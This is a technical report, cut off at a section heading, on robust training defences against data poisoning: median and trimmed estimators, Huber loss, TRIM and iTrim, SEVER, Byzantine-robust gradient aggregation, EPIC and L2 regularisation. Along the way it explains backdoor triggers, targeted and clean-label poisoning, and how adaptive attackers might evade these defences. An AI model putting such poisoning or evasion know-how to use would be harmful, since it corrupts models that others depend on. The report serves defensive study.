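# Robust training against data poisoning: limiting the influence of individual training points

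## Data poisoning and the influence of a single training point

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds, removes or changes some of the training examples so that the model performs worse in general or gives wrong outputs on chosen inputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the earliest known case to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a program that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter by putting long runs of words from ordinary correspondence into messages that the filter would learn as spam. After training, the filter rejected legitimate mail.

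An attacker can poison training data without breaking into any system. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that dataset builders often harvest text and images from anonymous sources on the web. An outsider can post corrupted material and wait for a crawler to collect it, or send it directly to a chatbot or spam filter that learns from what people submit.

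Robust training is a family of defences in which the developer leaves suspect data in place and changes how the model learns from it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on poisoning and sorts the defences into six families, including robust training, which "alters the training procedure to limit the influence of malicious points".

### Why one example can move a model

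Most training comes down to minimising an average. Given $n$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, the training procedure looks for the parameters $\theta$ (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer on one example is from the label. The gradient of this loss gives the direction in which it rises fastest as the parameters change, so training on the example moves the parameters the opposite way. At the minimum of the total training loss, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Neural networks rarely reach an exact minimum, but they approach one in small steps. Each step moves against the average gradient of a batch, so each example in the batch contributes to the step through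 its own gradient.

Every example has the same weight in this sum, $1/n$, but some affect the fitted model more than others. Under many common losses, an example that the model fits badly has a larger gradient than one it fits well. If the gradient can grow without limit, a single extreme example can offset thousands of ordinary ones. The simplest case is a model with one parameter, $\theta$, fitted to a set of readings $x_i$ with the squared distance $(x_i-\theta)^2$ as the loss. The mean of the readings minimises the average loss, and the gradient from each reading is proportional to its distance from $\theta$.

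An attacker works through the same procedure in reverse, starting from the desired result. Goldblum and colleagues write the attacker's task as two nested optimisation problems. The outer problem is to choose poisoned points, within whatever limits apply to them, so that the trained model gives the answer the attacker wants. The inner problem is to train the model on the poisoned and clean data together. For classical models such as support vector machines, the inner problem has an exact solution, which researchers used to solve the full problem in the early 2010s. For neural networks, attackers can only approximate the solution, for instance by running a few training steps and differentiating back through them.

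### What the attacker can do, wants and knows

Attacks in the literature insert new examples, delete existing ones, alter inputs, or flip labels. Flipping a label means changing the answer attached to an example without changing the input. When someone else assigns the labels, the attacker can change only the inputs, which researchers call clean-label poisoning. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone may submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or some other outside process determine whether the file is labeled malicious.

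Poisoning attacks have three kinds of aim, which *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a classifier that tells dogs from parrots. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants the model to be less accurate overall. Swapping labels between the two animals in part of the data tilts the boundary between the classes and raises errors on every sort of picture. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to label one particular photograph of a dog as a parrot while classifying nearly everything else correctly, and so places poisoned points where they bend the boundary around that photograph. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears when a trigger is present. Attackers put a yellow sticker on a small share of the training pictures, label those pictures "parrot", and later put a sticker on anything they want the model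 to misread. The idea goes back to 2017, when Gu and colleagues used a sticker to make a classifier take stop signs for speed limit signs.

These aims differ in how visible the damage is. NIST notes that a developer can usually detect indiscriminate poisoning by watching ordinary accuracy figures, which drop sharply. A model with targeted or backdoor poisoning will probably pass a test on normal inputs, because the test set is unlikely to contain the attacker's one target or the trigger. Unlike the other two, backdoors also require some control over the inputs that the finished model receives, because somebody has to present the trigger.

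Terms vary between sources. NIST calls indiscriminate poisoning "availability poisoning". The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) calls it "sabotage" in *Development-time threats*, part of its AI Exchange security guidance, and groups targeted attacks and backdoors under one name. A few attacks fit none of these categories. In *Truth Serum* (2022), the attacker adds a small amount of data to make the model leak private information about other people's training examples. Cinà and colleagues have elsewhere described "sponge" poisoning, which slows the model's answers without affecting its accuracy.

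An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their ability to tamper. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its training settings. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about these, though they may be able to send the model queries. NIST calls everything in between gray-box. An attacker without inside knowledge can often collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it and craft poison against the surrogate, relying on the poison to work on the real target too. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) gives a finer scale of attacker knowledge for attacks on overall accuracy. At the top, the attacker even has the test data, which is seldom realistic because owners keep it to themselves. At the bottom, the attacker has only the training data, and such attacks often failed against deep networks in the paper's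 experiments. The white-box case is the useful one for judging a defence because it includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs around it.

All robust training assumes that the developer controls the training run. In both surveys, Cinà and colleagues distinguish developers who gather untrusted data and train on it, either from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing model, from those who outsource the whole job to another firm. If that firm is the attacker, it can leave the defence out.

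### Measuring the budget

The poisoning budget is the number of training examples that the attacker may insert, remove or alter. Researchers state it as a count or as a share of the data. A fixed count becomes a smaller share as the dataset grows, so 500 examples are 1% of a training set of 50,000 but 0.00005% of a set of one billion. Adding clean data dilutes a fixed number of poisoned points only if the attack's success depends on their share of the data rather than their count, and the definition of the budget doesn't determine which it depends on.

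Published experiments tend to poison a large share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts the usual maximum at 30%, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* counts anything up to 10% as a small amount. An outsider would have to plant an enormous amount of material to poison 10% of a web-scale dataset. A defence that holds at 1% in a paper may therefore have been tested against a lot of poisoned data or very little, depending on the size of the dataset.

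A proof about poisoning needs a stricter measure, and many use the symmetric difference between two datasets, the number of examples that belong to one and not to the other. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, define the attacker's strength this way. Write $T$ for the clean training set and $U$ for the poisoned one:

$$|T \ominus U| = |T \setminus U| + |U \setminus T|$$

Each example the attacker inserts or deletes counts as one change. Altering an example, including flipping its label, counts as two, because it amounts to removing the original and inserting the changed version. This matters when comparing results, since a guarantee against ten changes covers ten insertions but only five alterations. Some papers instead treat label flips as a separate threat and count each flip as one change, as Levine and Feizi do in another part of the same work.

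Levine and Feizi treat a training set as a mathematical set, so two identical examples count as one. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses multisets, which count repeats. The difference matters when an attacker inserts many copies of the same example.

### Influence and the breakdown point

The influence of a training point is how much the trained model changes when that point enters, leaves or changes. For the mean there is an exact formula. If $n$ readings have mean $m$ and somebody adds one more reading $x$, the mean moves by

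$$\frac{x-m}{n+1}$$

Adding clean data reduces how much a given poisoned point shifts the mean, but it doesn't cap the shift, because the attacker can choose a more extreme value. If one poisoned reading of 1,000 is added to ten readings of 10, the mean rises by 990/11, or 90, to 100, which is far from every reading. The median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, stays at 10. With a million clean readings, the attacker could still shift the mean by 90 with a reading of about 90 million.

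The median holds because the poisoned reading counts only as one value above the middle. Moving it from 1,000 to a billion changes nothing. What the attacker can do is add more of them:

| Poisoned readings of 1,000 added to ten readings of 10 | Share of all readings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9% | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 33% | 340 | 10 |
| 9 | 47% | 479 | 10 |
| 10 | 50% | 505 | 505 |
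| 11 | 52% | 529 | 1,000 |

Nine poisoned readings do not change the median. A tenth makes the number of readings even, so the median becomes the midpoint between the largest clean value and the smallest poisoned one. The attacker can then move the median as far as they like by raising the poisoned values.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of corrupted data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far from the clean value. The version in general use comes from Donoho and Huber in 1983. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) describes it as the smallest fraction of arbitrary values that, when added to a sample of good observations, can move the estimate without bound. By that measure, the mean of $n$ clean readings breaks down at $1/(n+1)$, which is 1/11 here, and the median at 1/2. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median*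 (2020) gives both figures, along with those for an attacker who can replace readings but not add them. Replacement breaks the mean at $1/n$ and the median at $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$. For the ten readings, that means one replacement for the mean and five for the median. Five replacements are ten changes in symmetric difference, the same as the ten insertions in the table.

No sensible estimator can tolerate poisoning of more than half the readings. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) states this limit for equivariant estimators, roughly those whose output shifts by the same amount as the data when every reading is shifted equally. The restriction excludes trivial rules, such as one that always returns 10, which poisoning cannot affect because it ignores the data. When more than half the readings are poisoned, an estimator cannot tell from the values alone which group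 is clean.

An attacker can shift an estimate enough to change a decision even when the estimator has a high breakdown point. Suppose the ten clean readings are the whole numbers from 6 to 15, with a median of 10.5. Adding nine poisoned readings above 15 raises the median to 15, the largest clean value. The estimate has not broken down, since it is still within the range of the clean data, but the attacker has reversed any decision that depends on whether the true value is above 12.

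The idea also needs adapting for classifiers, because a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels and its output cannot be "arbitrarily far" from anything. For targeted attacks and backdoors, the relevant number is how many changes to the training data it takes to alter one prediction. Some defences provide a certificate, which is a proof that a given prediction stays the same under any poisoning within a stated limit. This is the closest equivalent for a classifier to the median's tolerance of nine bad readings.

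Influence functions are a statistical tool for estimating which training points matter most to a given prediction. Koh and Liang showed in 2017 that attackers can also use them to choose which points to modify to flip that prediction.

### Limiting influence, removing data and controlling its source

A developer worried about poisoned data could also try to find and remove it, or keep it out of the training set in the first place. NIST treats these defenses as separate from robust training, and they rest on different assumptions.

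Removal, or sanitisation, depends on poisoned points looking different from clean ones. Nelson and colleagues' early version for spam filters tested each example by adding it to the training data and rejected it if accuracy fell. Later methods look for outliers, or for clusters in the model's internal representation of the data. Cinà and colleagues, in the 2024 article, describe a trade-off for the attacker: smaller changes are harder to spot but also move the model less. This trade-off offers some protection against crude attacks but less against backdoors. NIST reports that Khaddaj and colleagues found that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. Detection also wrongly discards rare but genuine examples.

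Source controls, which act even earlier, include limits on who may edit the training data, records of where each item came from, and cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that expose later tampering. OWASP's guidance gives the example of LAION-400M, a dataset that stores links to images rather than the images themselves, so whoever controls a linked address can swap the image after the dataset's makers have approved it. A hash check can detect the swap, but not an image that was already poisoned when its hash was first recorded.

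Limiting the influence of each training point does not require sorting good points from bad, so it bounds the effect even of poison that passes every filter. The same bound applies to clean examples, so an unusual but correct example loses some of its influence too.

In practice, removing points and limiting their influence overlap. A training procedure that gives a suspicious point a weight of zero has removed it. TRIM, a defence for regression models, repeatedly fits the model and leaves out the points with the largest loss. NIST classifies it as robust training, while OWASP describes it as a way to identify and remove poisoned samples. Voting can also serve either purpose. Cretu and colleagues used a majority vote among models trained on subsets of the data to decide what to delete from the training set, whereas Levine and Feizi use such a vote to produce the model's answer and delete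 nothing. This report counts a method as limiting influence if the protection comes from a cap on a point's effect, whether or not anyone identifies the point as poisoned.

### What the OWASP guidance recommends

OWASP writes for people who build and run systems. Three of its controls against poisoning correspond to ideas in the research literature: distorting the training data, adding more training data, and training an ensemble.

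Distortion means adding noise to untrusted data, smoothing it, or perhaps compressing it in the case of images, so that the model can no longer pick out a trigger. OWASP acknowledges that developers have to find the right amount by experiment, and that the experiments cannot be conclusive because a later attacker may use cleverer attacks than those tested. Distortion does not help if an attacker can reach the data afterwards, so OWASP suggests applying it inside a separate, trusted training environment. Adding noise to an image also does not correct a flipped label.

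Adding more data, either new clean examples or slightly varied copies of existing ones, is meant to outnumber the poisoned examples. OWASP attaches the condition that the poisoned examples be few, and warns that the model may also forget harmless but unusual examples, or overfit. The table of readings shows why this condition is needed. Extra clean readings increase the number of poisoned readings the median can tolerate and reduce the effect of any fixed bad reading on the mean, but an attacker who can choose the reading can offset that reduction by choosing a more extreme one.

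For an ensemble, the developer splits the training set at random, trains a model on each part, and ignores any model whose output differs from the rest. OWASP says that this works less well the more poisoned samples there are, but doesn't say by how much. Levine and Feizi assign each example to a part by its own content, so inserting or deleting one example changes only one part and at most one vote. The margin of the vote then shows how many such changes a prediction can survive. The OWASP guidance is a reasonable list of things to try, but it gives no comparable figure for any of its three controls, so a developer who adopted all of them would still not know what size of attack the system could withstand.

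Researchers have tried to limit the influence of individual training points in five ways. The first replaces the ordinary average with averages and losses that give extreme points less weight. The second is regularisation, a penalty or constraint that keeps a model from fitting individual points closely. The third alters the training data with noise, augmentation and mixing. The fourth trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. The fifth clips each example's gradient during training, often with added noise, and under the right conditions clipping and noise together guarantee differential privacy.

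## Averages and losses that discount extreme points

Statisticians were dealing with corrupt readings long before anyone studied attacks on machine learning. In 1964 Peter Huber described contaminated data as a mixture. Most of it, a share $1-\varepsilon$, comes from the distribution under study, and the rest comes from another distribution $Q$ that could be anything at all:

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,Q$$

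A robust estimator has to stay close to the clean answer whatever $Q$ is. Huber's model suits an attacker who adds points without seeing the clean ones. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) assumes a stronger attacker, who inspects the clean sample and then replaces any share $\varepsilon$ of it, and so can remove helpful examples as well as insert harmful ones. The paper's theorems hold against this attacker, although in its experiments the attacker only adds points.

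### Capping, trimming and grouping

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the readings, and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. Huber's loss combines the two. Write $a$ for the residual, the gap between a reading and the estimate, and choose a threshold $\delta$:

$$\rho_\delta(a) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 & \text{if } |a| \le \delta \\ \delta\left(|a| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{if } |a| > \delta \end{cases} \qquad \rho_\delta'(a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } |a| \le \delta \\ \delta\,\mathrm{sign}(a) & \text{if } |a| > \delta \end{cases}$$

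The derivative measures how strongly a reading pulls on the estimate. This pull grows with the reading's distance from the estimate up to $\delta$, then stays constant. If $k$ poisoned readings of 1,000 are added to the earlier example of ten readings of 10, with $k$ less than ten, the estimate $\theta$ settles where the pulls balance, at $10(\theta - 10) = k\delta$. With $\delta = 1$, one poisoned reading moves the estimate to 10.1 and nine move it to 10.9. Poisoned readings of a billion would have the same effect. The estimate behaves like the median when $\delta$ is small and like the mean when $\delta$ is large.

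The cap limits a point's influence less completely in regression, where a linear model predicts $w \cdot x$ from an input $x$. The gradient for the weights $w$ is the capped derivative multiplied by $x$, so an example with an extreme input can still strongly influence the weights unless the developer also limits the range of the inputs.

The trimmed mean drops the same number of readings from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. If the readings are the whole numbers from 6 to 15, their mean is 10.5, and an attacker who adds two readings of 1,000 raises it to about 175. Dropping two readings from each end removes both poisoned values along with the 6 and the 7, and the remaining eight average 11.5. A third reading of 1,000 would survive the trimming and raise the result to about 121, so the developer has to trim at least as many readings from each end as the attacker can add.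 Even then some error remains, and the attacker can cause it with normal-looking values, since adding two readings of 15 instead would also give a trimmed mean of 11.5.

The median-of-means estimator splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. *$\ell_1$-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2018) traces the idea to Nemirovski and Yudin in 1983. It is mainly used for heavy-tailed data, in which genuine readings are occasionally huge. Lugosi and Mendelson survey that work in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019). The method also resists poisoning, because an added point can spoil only the average of its own group. With 1,000 readings in 21 groups, ten poisoned points can spoil at most ten averages, and the median stays within the range of the clean ones. Eleven poisoned points, about 1% of the data, can move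 it anywhere. Using more groups would protect against more poisoned points, but each average would include fewer readings and be noisier.

### Trimming a regression model: TRIM

Single numbers can be sorted to find the extreme ones, but training examples have no natural order, so a trimming method needs another way to decide which are extreme. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, use the loss under the current model. Their method, TRIM, takes $N = n + p$ examples, of which $p$ are poisoned, and starts by fitting a linear regression to a random subset of $n$. It then computes the loss of all $N$ examples, keeps the $n$ with the smallest loss and fits the model again. An example left out in one round can return in the next. The procedure stops when the loss on the retained set no longer changes, which took at most a few dozen rounds in their tests.

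The aim is to find the parameters and the subset of size $n$ that together give the smallest possible loss. For the best such pair there is a guarantee, and a short argument explains it. The clean data are themselves a subset of size $n$, so the winning subset cannot have a larger total loss than the clean data have under their own best model. At least $n-p$ of the examples in the winning subset are clean. Spread the whole of the loss over those clean examples alone, and with $\alpha = p/n$ and no regularisation their mean squared error is at most

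$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha} \times \text{(error of the model trained on clean data)}$$

With one poisoned point for every five clean ones, the factor is 1.25. The argument holds however the attacker chose the poison, but it does not cover $p$ of the clean examples, which may well be the unusual ones. It also applies to the best possible subset, whereas TRIM may stop at a good but suboptimal one.

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on three tasks: predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on peer-to-peer loans, and house prices. They poisoned 4% to 20% of the data, using an optimisation procedure that multiplied the model's mean squared error by as much as 155.7. With TRIM, the error was never more than about 1% above that of a model trained on clean data. On house prices, TRIM took 0.02 seconds on average. They optimised the poison against undefended regression, so the 1%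 figure applies to attacks that were not designed to get past TRIM.

Huber's loss did badly in the same experiments. In one test with ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, it raised the error to 3.28 times that of the undefended model. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to poison that resembles the training data, which a method built for outliers does not discount. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) reports the opposite result on the warfarin data. With 2% poison, the median error across seven kinds of model rose from 8.49 to 11.07, while the error of Huber regression rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. The difference is probably due to the attacks. Müller and colleagues took ordinary patient records and moved the dose to the far end of the permitted range, which produces large residuals,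 whose influence Huber's loss limits. Jagielski and colleagues could also tune the inputs, and used up to ten times as much poison.

A practical weakness of TRIM is that the developer must supply $p$. Müller and colleagues poisoned three datasets at 4% and ran TRIM with a range of guesses for $p$. The error rose when the guess was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and also when it was too high, because TRIM discarded good examples. A developer cannot choose $p$ by checking against held-out data, since those data may be poisoned too.

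Their remedy, iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing guesses and stops at the first one where the training loss changes by less than a set threshold. In their tests the loss fell steeply as long as there was poison left to remove and then levelled off. On the warfarin data iTrim brought the median error back to 8.51, and across 26 datasets it did consistently better than TRIM with a fixed guess of 14%. The levelling-off is easy to see when every poisoned point has a huge loss. An attacker who knew about iTrim could try to hide the levelling-off by spreading the losses out, but the attacker in these experiments knew nothing about the model or the defence.

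### Why many dimensions make the problem harder

Linear models of drug doses have at most a few hundred parameters. Larger models have far more, and the simplest robust averages get worse as the number grows. Suppose a developer averages vectors with $d$ coordinates by taking the median of each coordinate separately. If poison shifts each of 10,000 medians by 0.01, the total error, measured as Euclidean distance, is $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) gives a bound that also grows with $\sqrt{d}$. With up to a third of the points corrupted, the coordinate-by-coordinate median is very likely to lie within $3\sigma\sqrt{d}$ of the true mean, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the clean data.

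The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, has the same problem. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that an attacker can force an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ by placing all the poison on the same side of the mean. The Tukey median, another generalisation of the median, takes every direction into account and keeps the error at order $\varepsilon$ for well-behaved data. However, nobody can compute it at scale, because the best known algorithms take time exponential in $d$, according to *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016).

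Removing distant points fails for a related reason. Suppose the clean data follow a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. A typical clean point lies about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ from the mean, because small deviations in all the coordinates add up. An attacker can put 1% of the data at that distance, all in one direction. These poisoned points are no farther from the mean than typical clean points, but together they shift it by one standard deviation.

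The poisoned points can be detected because they share a direction. Along that direction, clean points have a standard deviation of 1 and every poisoned point sits at 100, so the variance is about 100, compared with about 1 elsewhere. Spectral methods use a fast, standard matrix calculation to find the direction of greatest variance, then remove the points that stand out along it. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) refined estimators that tolerate a constant share of corrupted data in any number of dimensions, and reduced the amount of data required.

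### Filtering gradients along one direction: SEVER

SEVER applies the spectral idea to training. Poison that moves a fitted model must have gradients that are large and that point in a consistent direction, since otherwise they would cancel. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the model in the usual way on all the current examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the fitted parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
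3. Find the direction $v$ in which these centred gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared component along $v$, that is, $\tau_i = \left((\nabla f_i(w) - \hat\nabla)\cdot v\right)^2$, where $f_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $w$ the fitted parameters and $\hat\nabla$ the average gradient.
5. Remove examples with the highest scores and train again, until no more need removing.

SEVER's guarantee assumes that the clean examples' gradients have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, whatever the parameters, and that their average is close to the gradient of the true loss, meaning the expected loss on clean data. Under these conditions, with probability at least 9/10, SEVER finds parameters where the gradient of the true loss is no larger than a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, plus any error left by the ordinary training procedure. The dimension $d$ does not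 appear in this bound, but the amount of data required grows roughly in proportion to it.

If the loss is convex, with a single valley, a model with a small gradient is close to the best available. The theorem still applies to neural networks, but their training can end at many points with a small gradient, and some of these are poor models. A model with a low average loss on clean data can also still have a backdoor.

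Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on linear models, including a spam filter with 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features, which they attacked with 96 variants of a strong poisoning method. The filter's error was 3% without poison. With 1% poison, the worst attack raised the error to 7.34% under SEVER and to between 13.43% and 20.48% under the other defences, which included dropping examples with a high loss or a large gradient. In a drug-design task with 10% poison, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without poison.

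In the drug-design task, most of the alternatives did worse than no defence. The poison had a lower loss than many real examples, so a filter based on loss removed good data and made the poison a larger share of what remained. TRIM also ranks examples by loss, although it repeats the ranking every round. Its good results on regression therefore don't carry over to attacks that keep the poison's loss low.

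SEVER's margin narrowed as the poison increased. At 3% poison in the spam data, its worst error was 13.53%. Some poisoned emails were classified correctly at first, so they had no gradient and SEVER could detect them only after removing others. A third round of filtering reduced the error from the worst of these attacks to 7.4%, but the experimenters added that round after seeing the failure. They had also used the true share of poison to set how many examples to remove, so in practice SEVER, like TRIM, needs a good estimate of that share. Diakonikolas and colleagues also note that real datasets often violate the main assumption, because clean gradients vary a great deal in a few directions.

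### Gradients from many contributors

SEVER filters points after the model has been fitted. A developer can instead take a robust average of the gradients at every training step, which is the natural choice when the gradients come from different parties. In distributed training, $n$ workers each compute a gradient on their own data and send it to a server, which combines the gradients and updates the model. Up to $f$ of the workers may be hostile, or "Byzantine", and send anything they like. A Byzantine worker is a stronger opponent than someone who poisons data, because a poisoned example can only produce gradients that some input and label would generate.

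Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no fixed weighted sum of the gradients tolerates even one hostile worker, because a worker who knows the other gradients can send one that makes the sum equal any chosen value.

The simplest fix is to take the median of each coordinate. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each coordinate and averages the rest. As long as hostile workers are a minority, both rules keep every coordinate of the result between the smallest and largest honest values. For trimming, this is because at least one of the $f+1$ largest values is honest, so no remaining value can exceed the largest honest one. The same argument applies to the smallest values. With both rules, the total error can still grow with dimension, because small errors in many coordinates add up.

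Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, treats each gradient as a whole. It adds up the squared distances from each gradient to its nearest neighbours and outputs the gradient with the smallest total. The original version requires $f < (n-2)/2$, where $f$ of the $n$ workers are hostile. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes one step so that Krum tolerates any hostile minority, $f < n/2$, and does the same for Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring gradients. Comparing every pair of workers takes time proportional to $n^2$, whereas averaging takes time proportional to $n$. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) is a more recent theoretical study of Multi-Krum and an optimal notion of robustness.

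*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) puts a number on what Krum guarantees. The squared distance between Krum's output and the average honest gradient is at most $\kappa$ times the honest gradients' own average squared distance from that average, where

$$\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

With 20 workers, $\kappa$ is 8 if 4 are hostile and 33 if 9 are. The bound depends on how much the honest workers' gradients disagree. When all the workers draw from the same pool of data, larger batches reduce this disagreement and tighten the bound. But if the workers are hospitals with different kinds of patients, their gradients differ even with large batches, so the bound stays loose. Krum may also follow one hospital's gradient and ignore the rest, even if no worker is hostile.

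Disagreement among honest workers hurts the median as well. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a one-parameter example in which three honest workers send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two hostile ones send −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1. An honest worker did send that value, but its sign is opposite to that of the honest average, so the model moves in the wrong direction. Trimming two values from each end also gives −0.1. The same paper notes that Krum's proof of convergence requires the spread of honest gradients to be small compared with the true gradient. This condition is hardest to meet late in training, because the true gradient shrinks near a minimum while the spread may not.

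A developer with a single dataset could treat each example as a contributor. But gradients from individual examples differ far more than gradients averaged over thousands of examples, which weakens the guarantees.

### Dropping examples isolated in gradient space

Individual gradients can still help find poison within a class. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, studied targeted attacks in which the attacker makes small changes to correctly labelled images. To work, the poisoned images must produce gradients like the one the target image would produce if it carried the attacker's label. When the model was trained from scratch, most did not, and only 8% of 500 poisoned images were responsible for the attack's success. When the developer retrained only the last layer of an existing model, about 90% were responsible, because that layer's gradients have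 fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate.

Trimming by loss removed many clean images and missed much of the poison because the effective poisoned images did not have the highest loss. But their gradients became isolated as training proceeded. Each image starts as a different picture, and its gradient moves towards the target's along a different path, away from the gradients of its class and of the other poisoned images.

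The EPIC defence first trains normally for several passes through the data. It then selects medoids in each class, the examples that best represent the gradients around them, and assigns every other example to the nearest medoid. EPIC drops any medoid that is isolated, with no other examples assigned to it. It repeats the selection every few passes. EPIC compares gradients at the input to the last layer because they are quick to compute.

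Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with 1% of the images poisoned. The attack was gradient matching, which they regarded as the strongest then available against a model trained from scratch. The results for a full training run depend on how many medoids EPIC selects:

| Medoids, as a share of the data | Attack success | Accuracy on test images |
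|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45% | 94.95% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 92.50% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 89.71% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 87.05% |

EPIC's smallest setting gave nearly all the protection, lowered accuracy by about two and a half points, and added about 40% to the training time. Larger settings lower accuracy by more than two points for each further point of protection. When the developer retrained only the last layer, EPIC cut the success of another attack, Bullseye Polytope, from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy. It did less well against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack with a hidden trigger, where success fell from 78.54% to 11.55% and accuracy fell from 94.42% to 88.28%.

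EPIC's theorem is narrower than TRIM's bound. It shows that, under a condition on the shape of the loss, training without the dropped examples reduces the loss much as training on the full dataset would, but it does not limit what the remaining poison can do. The evidence that EPIC works against poison is therefore experimental, and most of it comes from poisoned datasets that the attacks' inventors had published before EPIC existed. An attacker who knew about EPIC would want effective images whose gradients cluster together, so that none is isolated. Yang and colleagues argue that optimising for this would take a prohibitive amount of computation and might weaken the attack, but they leave open whether an attacker could get the same result by choosing the starting images well.

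## How regularisation limits the pull of poisoned points

Robust averages and filters discount or drop the examples that look extreme. Regularisation treats all examples alike and adds a cost for large parameters, so the data have to justify every move away from zero. The commonest form is the L2 penalty. It adds half the squared length of the parameter vector to the training loss, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$ that the developer chooses:

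$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

This is the penalty in ridge regression, and neural-network developers usually know it as weight decay.

### Estimating the effect of one example

Influence functions estimate an example's influence without retraining the model. Give an example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sets out how the fitted parameters respond:

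$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\hat\theta; z)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Adding one example to $n$ others corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/n$, so the parameters move by about $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell/n$. For the mean of a set of readings, this gives $(x-m)/n$, close to the exact shift of $(x-m)/(n+1)$.

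The new example pulls with its gradient, and the curvature of the existing loss resists. An L2 penalty adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Take a direction in which the curvature is $h$ and the example's gradient is $g$. The shift falls from $g/(nh)$ to $g/(n(h+\lambda))$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that is an elevenfold reduction where $h = 0.01$ and a reduction of only 1% where $h = 10$. (The gradient also changes somewhat, because the penalty moves the fit itself.)

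The penalty therefore protects most in the directions that the clean data constrain least. This is useful because each poisoned point can move the parameters furthest in those directions. In a linear model, for example, if a pixel is blank in every clean image, the clean loss has no curvature along that pixel's weight. If an attacker uses the pixel as a trigger, only the penalty limits how far the poisoned points move that weight.

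The chain rule carries the estimate through to a single prediction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses it to score training examples by their effect on one test input. With the penalty included, adding $z$ changes the loss on that input by about

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta; z_{\text{test}})^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta; z)$$

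These are approximations. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, acknowledge that the theory breaks down for non-convex models such as neural networks, though they found the estimates still informative there. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that removing a whole group of examples can move the parameters a long way, and the first-order estimate can then be inaccurate. This second weakness matters more for poisoning because attackers usually insert groups of points.

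### A bound for convex models

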